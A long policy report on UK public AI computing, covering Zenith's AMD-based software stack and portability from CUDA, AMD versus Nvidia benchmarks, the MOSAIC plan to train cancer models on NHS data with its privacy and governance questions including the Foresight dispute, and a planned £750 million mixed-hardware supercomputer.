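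AI Growth Zones are places where the government wants very large data centres. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) counts five, each able to support more than 500 megawatts, with faster connections to the electricity grid and lower energy bills. The government chose Culham as the first in January 2025. In a notice on Find a Tender, its procurement site, it repeated its commitment to scale each zone up to 500 megawatts. Five hundred megawatts is about 360 times Sunrise's power and a quarter of the capacity of all the data centres in Britain today.

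Culham's attraction is the powerful grid connection that served JET, a large European fusion experiment that closed in 2023. In a July 2024 notice, UKAEA gave the available supply as 575 megawatts at peak and 144 in steady use. The lower figure is the relevant one because a data centre needs power day and night, not for seconds at a time as JET did. A steady 144 megawatts would run a hundred machines like Sunrise, but the zone would need much more to reach 500 megawatts.

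The government's fusion strategy includes £125 million for the zone, according to Computer Weekly, and £45 million of that is for Sunrise. In August 2025, UKAEA's *Invitation to Express an Interest* (2025) offered potential partners a first plot of at least 10 acres for the data centre. UKAEA does not seem to have announced a developer since. At the end of November 2026, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) still listed the Culham data centre as a proposal, along with others in Bicester and Kidlington, and reported some local opposition to the three plans.

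Sunrise, the zone's first computer, is therefore probably running, or about to run, in another organisation's building. The hosting contract ends in May 2029. If Culham has a data centre by then, UKAEA could move Sunrise there, but the GPUs would be three years old and UKAEA might prefer to fill the new building with newer ones.

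## The open software the lab is to develop

Most of the software that SAIL would build on already runs on Zenith. Zenith's user guide therefore gives a good idea of how much of that software is open and how much work it takes to move a program from one company's chips to another's.

### From a program to the chip

Suppose a researcher uses PyTorch, a framework that supplies ready-made parts for building AI models, to multiply two large grids of numbers. The researcher doesn't have to specify how the GPU should do the multiplication, because PyTorch calls a maths library that picks a routine to suit the chip and the size of the grids. If no library covers a calculation, the researcher writes a small program called a kernel and compiles it for the chip. The driver, which is part of the operating system, then reserves memory on the GPU and sends it the work. Built-in control programs called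 firmware start the GPU's circuits.

Two more layers of software determine which GPUs the program gets. A job scheduler called Slurm runs Zenith's queue, and cloud software sets up the nodes, networks and storage that Slurm uses.

| Layer | On Zenith | On a machine with Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, open source | PyTorch, open source |
| Libraries and compiler | ROCm, almost all open source | CUDA, mostly proprietary |
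| Driver | Open source | Partly open source |
| Firmware | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Job scheduler | Slurm, open source | Usually Slurm |
| Cloud software | OpenStack and StackHPC's tools, open source | Varies |

AMD licenses each part of ROCm separately. Most parts listed in AMD's *ROCm licenses* have the MIT licence, which lets anyone change the code and sell the result. The driver has the stricter GNU licence, under which anyone who distributes a changed version must share the source. AMD supplies two minor items, a decoder for performance records and some optimisations for ordinary processors, without source code.

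A Cambridge engineer who finds a bug in a ROCm library can fix it without waiting for AMD. If the bug is in a proprietary CUDA library, the engineer has to report it to Nvidia and wait. But only AMD can repair a fault in its GPUs' firmware.

### StackHPC's cloud software

StackHPC, the Bristol company behind the cloud layer, builds it around OpenStack, an open-source program for running a data centre as a cloud. OpenStack lets an operator divide one machine into separate systems by changing settings instead of cables. StackHPC has added several open-source tools of its own. Kayobe installs OpenStack, and the Slurm Appliance sets up a working Slurm system on top. Azimuth is a web portal where scientists choose ready-made computing platforms from a catalogue, according to OpenInfra's *Meet StackHPC*.

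*StackHPC at ISC* (Telfer, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists Zenith, Sunrise and Dawn as OpenStack systems. The same cloud layer has therefore worked on both Intel and AMD GPUs, which is the best evidence so far that part of Cambridge's software doesn't depend on the chip. It still needed some adapting, as Azimuth gained support for AMD GPUs only in its July 2026 release (Heffernan, simon and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating Upstream Q3 2026*).

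The software is free to use, but Cambridge also needs people who understand it. In late April 2026, researchers disclosed CopyFail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user administrator powers, which is serious on a machine that hundreds of strangers share. StackHPC sent its Slurm customers a tested workaround within 24 hours. Cambridge could in principle drop StackHPC and keep all the software, but it would have to find that expertise elsewhere. Heffernan and colleagues write that several customers wanted to help develop Azimuth but found the documentation for some parts sparse.

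### Nvidia's purchase of Slurm's developer

In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. Zenith, which is meant to reduce dependence on Nvidia, therefore relies on a scheduler whose development Nvidia now leads.

Cherney and Nellis of Reuters spoke to five people in AI and supercomputing who feared that Nvidia would favour its own chips, for example by writing updates for them first. Some pointed to Bright Computing, a maker of similar software that Nvidia bought in 2022, and said its product still ran on other companies' chips but performed worse on them without extra work. Nvidia disputes this. When it announced the purchase of SchedMD, Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral". Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter on the website of the US Senate Banking Committee (2026), objected that this did not commit Nvidia to releasing every future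 feature as open source.

Slurm's licence protects Cambridge well against losing the software, because Nvidia can't withdraw the versions it has already released, and other developers can build on them. It gives much less protection against neglect, because if Nvidia were slow to support AMD's next GPU, someone else would have to write and maintain that code. One engineer told Reuters that AMD's chips due in late 2026 would be an early test.

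### Why CUDA code is hard to move

A program written for CUDA uses commands that work only with Nvidia's tools, and it often calls Nvidia libraries that have no exact equivalent elsewhere. Replacing these is mostly routine. Tuning is harder to transfer because it depends on the chip's design. For example, an Nvidia GPU runs parallel strands of a calculation in groups of 32, while AMD's MI355X uses groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may leave half of each AMD group idle, and a few such kernels give wrong answers.

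The work of adapting software locks owners in to the GPUs they already have. If an owner has 50 tuned kernels and each takes a week to adapt and check, moving to AMD would take one engineer about a year. A cheaper GPU is worth buying only if it saves more than the cost of that engineer's time.

The easiest way to avoid lock-in is to write code only in a framework such as PyTorch, whose developers have already adapted it to each make of chip. This is enough for many AI researchers, but not for those who need their own kernels or use add-on packages that contain CUDA code.

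Such code can often be translated into HIP, AMD's programming language for GPUs. SHARCNET, a Canadian academic computing network, calls HIP's syntax a clone of CUDA's, and HIP's compiler can produce programs for both AMD and Nvidia GPUs. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta translates its code. A tool first replaces the CUDA commands with their HIP equivalents. AI agents then try to compile the result, using the error messages to correct the code until it compiles. They can also write substitutes for missing libraries. This makes switching much easier, but a program that compiles may still be slow or subtly wrong, so a hospital would have to test it as carefully as before.

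Programmers can also write in a portable language from the start. SYCL, which Cambridge taught during its partnership with Intel, has compilers for all three companies' GPUs. Kokkos, a C++ library from American national laboratories, lets a programmer write each loop once and converts it to CUDA, HIP or SYCL. HIP is less portable. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026) lists only an early prototype for running it on Intel's GPUs.

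An open standard still needs someone to maintain its compilers. In *Performance Portability Explained* (2026), researchers who tested part of a weather model found that Intel no longer supported or distributed the compiler and add-on they had used to run SYCL on Nvidia chips. They could not install them on a new machine, though another SYCL compiler covered the same GPU. SYCL also has few direct users on Aurora, the American supercomputer with the same type of GPU as Dawn. According to *Aurora* (2025), none of its science projects had chosen SYCL for portability. Most used a layer such as Kokkos, which often produces SYCL underneath. Cambridge's work on SYCL is still useful, but scientists who want to change chips every few years may be better off with Kokkos.

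### Running a PyTorch program on Zenith

To use PyTorch on Zenith, a researcher loads AMD's software, creates a private Python environment and installs the version of PyTorch that AMD supplies for the MI355X. The University of Cambridge provides a one-line test that counts the available GPUs by calling `torch.cuda.device_count()`. The command works even though Zenith has no Nvidia GPUs, because PyTorch uses the device name "cuda" for both Nvidia and AMD chips. It also uses "nccl", the name of Nvidia's communication library, for AMD's equivalent. Cambridge therefore tells users that code written for Nvidia GPUs generally runs unchanged.

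The main exception in Cambridge's guide concerns training on more than one node. Each GPU runs its own copy of the program, and each copy needs a number and the network address of a coordinator. PyTorch users normally use a launcher called torchrun to supply these. On Zenith, torchrun works on the eight GPUs of a single node, but communication between nodes fails. In late November 2026 Cambridge still had not fixed this, and it asked anyone who needed torchrun on several nodes to contact support.

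Researchers can still train on many nodes by using Slurm's launcher, srun, or mpiexec. These launchers store each copy's number under different names, so the user usually has to add a few lines to translate them. This may take an experienced user an hour and a newcomer a day or more. The fault is probably in Zenith's setup, not the GPUs, because AMD's *Multi-node setup for AI workloads* (2026) explains how to train across nodes with earlier Instinct chips. A hospital trying AMD for the first time may not know that and could blame the chips.

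People coming from Dawn have slightly more to change than people coming from Nvidia machines. On Dawn, PyTorch users load an Intel extension and send their models to a device called "xpu", according to the University of Cambridge's instructions. On Zenith they have to remove the extension and write "cuda" instead. Some users will have avoided this by writing AI code for both Intel and Nvidia GPUs, which should need little or no change on Zenith. Cambridge ran a workshop on writing such code in September 2025, described in the University of Cambridge's *RSECon25 Dawn Workshop*.

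Users who compile their own programs have more to do. The University of Cambridge's *Running jobs on DAWN* recommends Intel's compilers, which accept SYCL. Zenith's guide recommends AMD's, which are not SYCL compilers, so SYCL users would have to install a suitable compiler themselves or ask Cambridge to. All users have to rewrite their job scripts for nodes with eight GPUs instead of four. They may also want to divide large models differently, because a model that filled all four GPUs of a Dawn node would fit on two Zenith GPUs.

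### AMD and Nvidia in training

The most relevant training results for Zenith come from Zhang and colleagues at Meta and AMD. Because AMD makes Zenith's GPU, the study is not independent. The researchers compared the MI350X, an air-cooled version of that GPU, with Nvidia's B200, from the same generation. On average, the MI350X trained Meta's recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on, at 101% of the B200's speed.

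Meta allowed each AMD chip 1,000 watts but limited the B200 to 750, below its usual 1,000, because of the cooling in its data centres. If both chips ran at their limits, the B200 did about a third more training per unit of electricity. AMD's result also took a lot of engineering. After engineers moved the code to AMD's chips, Meta's improvements made training up to 1.5 times as fast. A hospital with one programmer would begin closer to the speed before those improvements, though it would benefit from the ones Meta and AMD have added to PyTorch and ROCm.

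An independent test of older chips was much less favourable to AMD. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured how quickly three GPUs trained a language model at various power limits. At one middle limit, AMD's MI300X processed about 13,100 tokens per second, against 24,900 for Nvidia's H100 and 22,300 for its H200. Even at its highest limit, the MI300X reached only 16,800. It did better at running a trained model, beating both Nvidia chips at low power limits but falling behind at higher ones.

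The MI300X had better specifications than the H100, so the likely cause is software. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier independent test in which the MI300X achieved about 620 of its advertised 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits, and attributes the shortfall to immature libraries. ROCm has improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to Zenith's speed.

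### AMD and Nvidia in inference

There are independent tests of inference on the MI355X itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs the AgentX benchmark, which replays real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request contained 88,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel, and the median answer contained 413. The results are therefore more relevant to a service that processes long documents than to a chatbot.

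The result depended heavily on the inference engine, the program that loads a model and organises users' requests. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, in mid-August 2026 the MI355X using the open-source engine SGLang matched the B200 using vLLM, another open-source engine, on performance per dollar. The B200 was ahead when both chips used SGLang. On 21 August, improvements to vLLM by Nvidia and the start-up Inferact put the B200 ahead with either engine, without any change to the hardware.

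AMD also makes its own engine, ATOM. With ATOM, the MI355X beat the B200 running vLLM on response time, but not the B200 running SGLang. SemiAnalysis adds that most AI companies don't want to use ATOM for live services. Without ATOM, AMD can be far more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, which tested a different model with SGLang on both companies' chips, found Nvidia up to five times cheaper per token when each user receives 150 tokens per second. But SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that the MI355X with ATOM beat one of Nvidia's much larger rack systems at some settings.

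AMD's software is improving quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that new kernels and better settings raised the MI355X's peak output on one model from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per GPU between February and May 2026. Long agent sessions also ran slowly because ROCm lacked a command for copying many pieces of data at once. AMD added the command in version 7.14, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, and Cambridge now tells PyTorch users to install that version. SemiAnalysis describes several years of work with AMD's software developers in *AgentX industry impact*, so it is not a complete outsider.

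Vendors' own comparisons are more flattering. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) put the MI355X 30% and 27% ahead on two models and 14% behind on a third. The test that showed the 30% lead also used ATOM. *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, 2026), a summary of the work, says it was done "in partnership with" another organisation, so it is best treated as a vendor's benchmark. SemiAnalysis' benchmark has so many settings that both Nvidia and AMD can find favourable ones. In March 2026 Nvidia used its data to advertise a huge lead for its rack system. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) used data from the same benchmark to argue that the MI355X often equals or beats that system.

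### Scientific programs

Three tests from 2026 used Kokkos to run the same scientific code on different companies' chips. None included the MI355X, but they give some idea of how well portable code works.

In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers used AI to convert a climate model from Fortran, an old scientific language, to Kokkos. A test run on Nvidia's GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI, took 47.3 seconds, compared with 81 for the old version. The new version took 52.6 seconds on AMD's MI300A, 11% longer than on the GH200, even though the AMD chip's memory has a higher rated speed. This may be because the researchers had reused settings chosen for Nvidia.

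*Performance Analysis of Low-Order, GPU-accelerated Finite Element Kernels using Kokkos* (2026) covered GPUs from all three companies, including the Intel GPU in Dawn. One version of the code performed comparably on nodes of each type, though the MI300A was slower than expected from its specifications. A change to how the program added up its results made it 27% faster on the MI300A but 13% slower on AMD's older MI250X. Tuning can therefore make a program specific to one generation of chips as well as to one company.

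The third test, an ocean model in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026), ran slowly on an AMD machine. The developers had written a faster way of moving data between GPUs but enabled it only when the program was compiled for CUDA, so on AMD the program skipped it without warning. The fault was easy to miss because the answers were still correct. The developers fixed it by changing about ten places in the code.

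### Is the planned software open and interoperable?

AMD promises that SAIL will provide "open and interoperable AI infrastructure". "Open" means the software has an open licence and "interoperable" means it works with other companies' products, so the two can be checked separately. If the software is interoperable, a hospital could replace its AMD GPUs with Nvidia's and keep most of its code.

PyTorch and OpenStack pass both tests. ROCm passes the first almost completely but the second only partly. Programs written in HIP can run on Nvidia's chips, but ROCm's fastest libraries are for AMD chips. ATOM is only for AMD chips. AMD's phrase will be fairly accurate if SAIL builds on PyTorch and Kokkos, but "interoperable" will be hard to justify if it builds on ATOM.

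An open software platform can also run on Nvidia hardware. Isambard-AI uses only Nvidia GPUs, and the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes its platform in similar terms, with open-source software and open standards wherever possible. AMD's libraries and compiler are also open, while Nvidia's are mostly closed.

A second supplier gives the UK more choice and bargaining power, and open software would add to both. If AMD stopped maintaining a library, British engineers could take it over, at some cost. Meta, too, uses chips from several manufacturers to cut costs, secure its supplies and avoid lock-in.

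The objection is that years of tuning for AMD could create a new dependence, even if all the code is open. Meta's engineers, for example, enlarged some models to use the MI350X's 288 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs 250 gigabytes fits on that chip, but on a B200, which has 180, someone would have to split it between two GPUs and test it again. The ocean model's fault could also occur in reverse. If SAIL's engineers tested only on AMD hardware, they could easily write code that runs slowly on Nvidia's chips, and nobody would notice until a hospital tried to switch.

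This dependence would be milder than dependence on CUDA, because outsiders could read the code and repair it. It would still be expensive for a hospital, which would have to retest its diagnostic tools after every repair. Regular tests on other companies' chips would prevent most of the problem, and they are much cheaper to start at the beginning of a project than five years in.

### What SAIL could publish

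SAIL could answer the objection by running the same program on several companies' hardware and publishing the results. It might take a model that finds tumours in scans and run it on Zenith, Isambard-AI and, while it lasts, Dawn. On each machine, engineers would first run the program with only the changes needed to make it work, then spend ten working days improving it. For both stages, SAIL would publish the running time, the electricity used, any differences in the diagnoses and the hours the engineers worked. A hospital could learn from the first set of figures what to expect if it has no specialist staff, and from the second what it could gain by hiring some.

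Isambard-AI's chips are older than Zenith's, so this would be a fair test of how easily the program moves but not of which company makes the faster GPU. SAIL could rent a few B200s from a cloud company to test that. It would also have to repeat the tests, perhaps every six months, and report the version of every program used, since a single software update changed the ranking in August.

SAIL could publish its code under an open licence, list any parts that work only on AMD's chips, and automatically test each change on at least one other make of GPU. It would also have to disclose who can approve changes. If only AMD's employees could approve them, a British engineer's fix for Nvidia hardware might wait indefinitely for approval.

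The most convincing evidence would be moving an entire application to another company's chips. SAIL could give one that it had developed on AMD's chips to engineers who had not worked on it, and publish how many days they needed to get it running properly.

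## Cancer models built on NHS data

The Multimodal Oncology Sovereign AI Collaboration (MOSAIC) is a plan to use Zenith to train cancer models on NHS patients' data. SAIL's partners promise trusted AI tools for healthcare and public services, and MOSAIC is the closest match to that promise, though they have not named a project that will produce such a tool.

### MOSAIC's partners and plans

King’s College London described MOSAIC on 10 July 2026 as part of a wider partnership on healthcare AI. The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, which King's leads with the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', will work with the University of Cambridge, Cambridge University Hospitals and other NHS trusts that King's did not name. (The company Owkin has a separate $50 million cancer project, also called MOSAIC, according to European Biotechnology's *PharosAI partners with 10x Genomics on spatial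 cancer data*.)

The partners and the computer are settled, but the rest of the programme is still a plan. It "aims to create" what King's calls an independent NHS asset, presumably a model under the NHS's control. Hospitals would use it to diagnose cancer, choose treatments and predict outcomes, and it would also help develop drugs. King's gave no budget, timetable or number of patients, and did not mention any approval to use the data. Some work may have started, since the University of Cambridge wrote in June that researchers were "beginning to build NHS-scale cancer AI models". Cambridge University Hospitals says only that Zenith could use "millions of cancer cases".

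The announcements of SAIL and MOSAIC don't mention each other, but the two projects' purposes overlap a great deal. AMD says SAIL will explore foundation models and trusted research environments, among other things, and MOSAIC needs both. MOSAIC also has willing hospitals and uses a machine run by SAIL's future host, so if SAIL can't help MOSAIC, it will probably struggle to help public bodies without these advantages, such as a tax office.

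### How a multimodal cancer model works

Most large medical models so far use only coded records. They treat a patient's history like a sentence, with each diagnosis or prescription as a word, and learn to predict what comes next. For example, Delphi-2M learned from the records of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research database, and estimates the risk of more than 1,000 conditions (The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1,000 conditions using health records*). *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, used 7.6 billion events from the records of 23 million GP patients.

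A multimodal model also takes in other kinds of data, which matters for cancer because much of the information about a tumour is in images. For example, a hospital might have the following data on a 64-year-old patient with a lump in one lung.

| Data | Size | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 300 images, 79 million points in all | Lists of numbers describing the lump and the tissue around it |
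| Pathology slide, a thin slice of the tumour under a microscope | 3.6 billion pixels | One list of numbers for each of about 72,000 small tiles |
| Genetic test | 500 genes | The mutations found |
| Records | 300 coded events and 20 letters | A sequence of codes and words |

Each kind of data has its own neural network, called an encoder, which converts it into lists of numbers. Another network then combines these into a single list of perhaps 1,000 numbers that represents the patient. Two patients with similar cancers should end up with similar lists, even if one was scanned in London and the other in Cambridge.

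The networks learn to do this by predicting a hidden part of a patient's data, such as a genetic test result, from the rest. Doctors don't need to label the data, so the networks can learn from far more cases than doctors could review. The networks also learn to cope with missing data, which is important because many patients never have a genetic test.

A hospital can then adapt the model to a particular question. It might take data from 2,000 past patients who received a certain drug, use the model to convert each patient's data into 1,000 numbers, and train a small network to predict from those numbers whether the tumour shrank. For the 64-year-old, the network might predict a 70% chance that the drug will work. Another small network might predict from the slide alone that the tumour has a treatable mutation, so the doctor could order the genetic test urgently.

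Computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If one GPU encoded 2,000 tiles per second, encoding a million slides would take about 10,000 GPU hours, which is the limit for a newcomer's award on Zenith. Training would take many times more, but GPU hours are still much easier to get than permission to use a million patients' slides.

### Trusted research environments

Researchers often have to analyse NHS records inside a trusted research environment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a cancer drug works less well in people with diabetes. The environment's operator first checks the researcher's training and gets a signed agreement. A committee decides whether the project is worthwhile and fits the purpose for which the NHS collected the data. Staff replace names and NHS numbers with a code and supply only the records the project needs. The researcher logs in remotely and can't download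 anything. At the end, staff inspect the results and might, for example, remove a table row that describes only two patients.

A large model makes it harder to keep the data in one secure environment, because few such environments have enough GPUs. MOSAIC's partners have not explained how patients' data will reach Zenith. A million slides might take up 1.5 petabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in two weeks, so security is the main difficulty. Many other people use Zenith, and a Linux flaw like CopyFail could let any of them read patients' records. Cambridge could use its cloud software to separate some nodes and storage from the rest. It would also have to encrypt the data, log administrators' actions and wipe the nodes before anyone else used them.

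Engineers are working on such extensions. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, lists a project called FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension). Judging by its name, the project aims to apply one environment's rules to computers elsewhere. SAIL could do something similar for Zenith, which would directly benefit MOSAIC.

Another option is to leave the data in the hospitals. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a central server, which combines them. *Securing patient data in large-scale AI healthcare development* (King's College London, 2026) describes FLIP, the AI Centre's existing open-source software for this. But the hospitals would need their own GPUs, and Zenith would be little used. As a compromise, hospitals could run the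 encoders and send Zenith only the resulting lists of numbers. These would be much smaller than the slides and harder, though not always impossible, to turn back into images.

Checking the results is harder, because staff can read a table with 50 entries but not a model with a billion internal numbers, some of which may encode details of individual patients. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, proposes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that models stay in the secure environment and only findings leave. It argues that researchers could test a model's safety there too. That would protect patients well, but King's wants tools for use in hospitals. A hospital could send a new patient's data into the environment and get a prediction back, but someone would then have to run the environment as a live medical service.

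### How much medical models memorise

The best recent evidence on leakage is fairly reassuring for models trained on very large numbers of patients. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the hospital records of 228,508 people in MIMIC-IV, an American research dataset. They compared its performance on these records with its performance on the records of people it had not seen. A model that has learned only general medicine should do equally well on both groups.

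First, the researchers gave the model part of a patient's history and asked it to continue. With long histories, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for people in the training data than for people outside it. Next, they tried to extract a diagnosis of depression, using just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data. The best version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data who had it, and 16.8% for similar patients it had never seen, so the attack would not have helped anyone find out whether a particular person had depression.

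The third test was more sensitive. The researchers trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Nothing else in the record predicts the label, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data. But a model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000.

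That last result matters for cancer research because hospitals would often adapt a foundation model to a rare cancer using a few hundred patients, and the adapted versions might leak much more than the original. The study's main model was also small, with 49.5 million internal numbers, or about 217 per patient. A model with a billion, trained on a million patients, would have 1,000 per patient and so more room to memorise. Stibbe and colleagues did not test scans or doctors' letters, which often contain more distinctive details than coded records. MOSAIC should therefore run its own tests, both on its main model and on every adapted version that leaves the secure environment.

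### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes more than 10 billion events from 2018 to 2023, including admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the researchers started from Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They hoped to predict events such as heart attacks early enough to prevent them.

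Weeks after the project's public announcement in May 2025, family doctors objected that Foresight was using GP records the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known about this. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer investigated, Pulse reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

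medConfidential went further in a complaint that July, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It argued that Foresight had skipped the usual independent reviews and that HDR UK had in effect approved the project itself, as part of a larger Covid project. It also objected to the claim that the data was anonymous. For example, a woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique set of dates. Anyone who knew her children's birthdays could find her record, and with it every other diagnosis she has had.

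NHS England defended the project by saying that the data was de-identified and that neither the data nor the model left its secure environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computing but could not see the data or the model. NHS England also said the project had been through "rigorous approval processes". However, according to minutes quoted by medConfidential, the GP advisory group discussed the larger project in 2020 and 2021, before work on Foresight began in 2023. The security seems to have been good, but the GPs' objection was about what the data was for.

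medConfidential reports in *The Adolescent Health Study* that Foresight has not resumed. It also reports that the Information Commissioner found NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project. medConfidential disputes this and is not a neutral source, but the public can't easily check its account because the Information Commissioner's Office withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

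In August 2026 the researchers published a paper on Foresight, confirming that they had trained several versions and run initial tests before the pause, but had not asked to release any results from the secure environment. The ministers who praised the project in 2025 therefore had no checked results to rely on. A new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the Covid GP data. A project like Foresight might now get the permission that the GPs thought was missing, though it would still have to apply.

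MOSAIC's position is easier in one respect. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice legally controls its own patients' records. By contrast, a few large hospital trusts could supply enough scans and slides to begin. But King's researchers also worked on Foresight, and critics will probably look for the same faults. MOSAIC could avoid repeating them by publishing its approvals and the full list of intended uses before training starts, because removing one patient's influence from a finished model is very difficult.

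Researchers can get permission to train such models. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used the GP records of 868,691 people with heart failure, obtained through the standard approval process of the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a UK research service.

### The case for training on public machines

The main argument for using Zenith is that public bodies would control the data and the finished model. They could decide who uses the model, let outsiders test it and withdraw it if it harmed patients. If a company trained the model on its own computers, the NHS would have only the rights in its contract, and a foreign court might be able to order access to the data.

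Money is another reason. Time on Zenith is free for approved research, and one shared model would save each hospital from buying its own. The NHS could also negotiate better terms with drug companies if it had a working model to license, instead of only raw data.

Running a model on public computing infrastructure doesn't guarantee that people will trust it, though. Foresight ran on an American company's cloud, but the GPs would have had the same main objection if it had run in Cambridge.

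### Objections and replies

Most patients whose data is used to train a cancer model will never have consented to it, as is often the case in British research. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, used Cambridge hospital data without individual consent, on the grounds that the study had ethical approval, was retrospective and used anonymised data. The practical defence is that many cancer patients have died, and a model trained only on survivors who could consent would predict survival poorly.

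That defence depends on public trust, which has suffered. In July 2026 NHS England admitted that it had not disclosed in its paperwork that staff of Palantir, an American data company, could see identifiable patient data (Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). James Frith, the minister who had attended Zenith's launch and since moved to health, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of data sharing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months. In May the BMA had urged GPs to stop sharing data outside their practices, as part of a dispute over their contract (Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*).

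MOSAIC could respect every opt-out, even where the law doesn't require it for de-identified data. The 60,000 people who recently opted out are only about 0.1% of England's population, so leaving them out would have very little effect on the model. If growing distrust led many more people to opt out, the missing data would have a much larger effect.

Hospitals have to prepare the data before anyone can train on it. Many tissue samples are still on glass, and scanning a million slides at two minutes each would keep one scanner busy for nearly four years. Staff also have to match slides to the right patients and remove names from letters, and hospitals have few people to spare. PharosAI, a separate cancer project, pays to digitise and sequence samples from two NHS trusts, according to King's College London. MOSAIC could reuse that data if the permissions allow it, and start with hospitals that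 already scan their slides for routine diagnosis. It gets free GPU hours, but it will still need money for hospital staff.

Data vary between hospitals because large teaching hospitals treat more complicated cancers than smaller ones and have different equipment. If one hospital sees the most advanced tumours and its scanner gives slides a blue tint, a model may learn to treat the tint as a sign of advanced cancer, and would then misjudge patients elsewhere. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports that Delphi-2M also picked up biases from its training data.

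Chris Tomlinson, one of Foresight's lead researchers, argued in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* that national data represents minority groups and rare diseases, which research often leaves out. This is a good argument for including more hospitals, but MOSAIC will probably start with only a few. It should test the model at hospitals that supplied no training data and publish the results by age, sex and ethnic group. The heart failure study did the first of these, training its model on one GP database and testing it on 53,599 patients from another.

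Cambridge University Hospitals expects that companies could license tools built with Zenith to develop new drugs. Neither the trust nor King's has said who would own the tools or receive the fees. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, warns that British research can end up building capabilities for overseas businesses while public spending makes the country more dependent on them. Calling a model "sovereign" does little to prevent this. The software company OneAdvanced used the word for a model it developed with Nvidia and trained on NHS patients' requests for appointments and advice (TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026)).

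But drug companies have the money and expertise to turn a prediction into a treatment, so patients could lose out if the NHS refused to work with them. The NHS could instead keep ownership of the model, charge companies for using it inside the secure environment, and require them to give NHS hospitals free access to any resulting diagnostic tool. The trusts will have most influence over these terms before they hand over their data.

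## The government's planned £750 million mixed-hardware supercomputer

The next machine planned for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) would combine several kinds of AI chip, whereas Dawn, Isambard-AI and Zenith each use one company's GPUs. The government announced it at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026, two days before the SAIL announcement, with a budget of £750 million, about 21 times the public investment in Zenith. So far the project consists of a plan, a search for a site and, since December, contracts with three British start-ups for some of the chips.

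### One task on several kinds of chip

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations that might host the machine, describes the design. An established vendor would supply a "spine" of general-purpose AI hardware, probably GPUs. Several modules of chips specialised for inference would connect to the spine, and a quantum computer might be added later. All the parts would share storage and a fast network, and software would divide the work among them.

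Specialised chips make sense because a language model does two kinds of work. It first processes the whole request at once, using each parameter that the chip fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. The speed of the arithmetic limits this stage, which GPUs handle well. The model then writes its answer token by token, and the speed of the memory becomes the limit, as it does on Zenith. A chip designed only for writing answers can have fast memory right beside the arithmetic circuits and leave out the circuits for 64-bit numbers. It might write much faster than a GPU but would be nearly useless for simulating the weather.

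DSIT particularly wants the machine to run AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks. Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find a material that absorbs carbon dioxide. DSIT has not published how the software would divide such a task, but it could go like this:

1. The software sends ten long scientific papers, about 100,000 tokens, to the GPUs, which process them in a few seconds.
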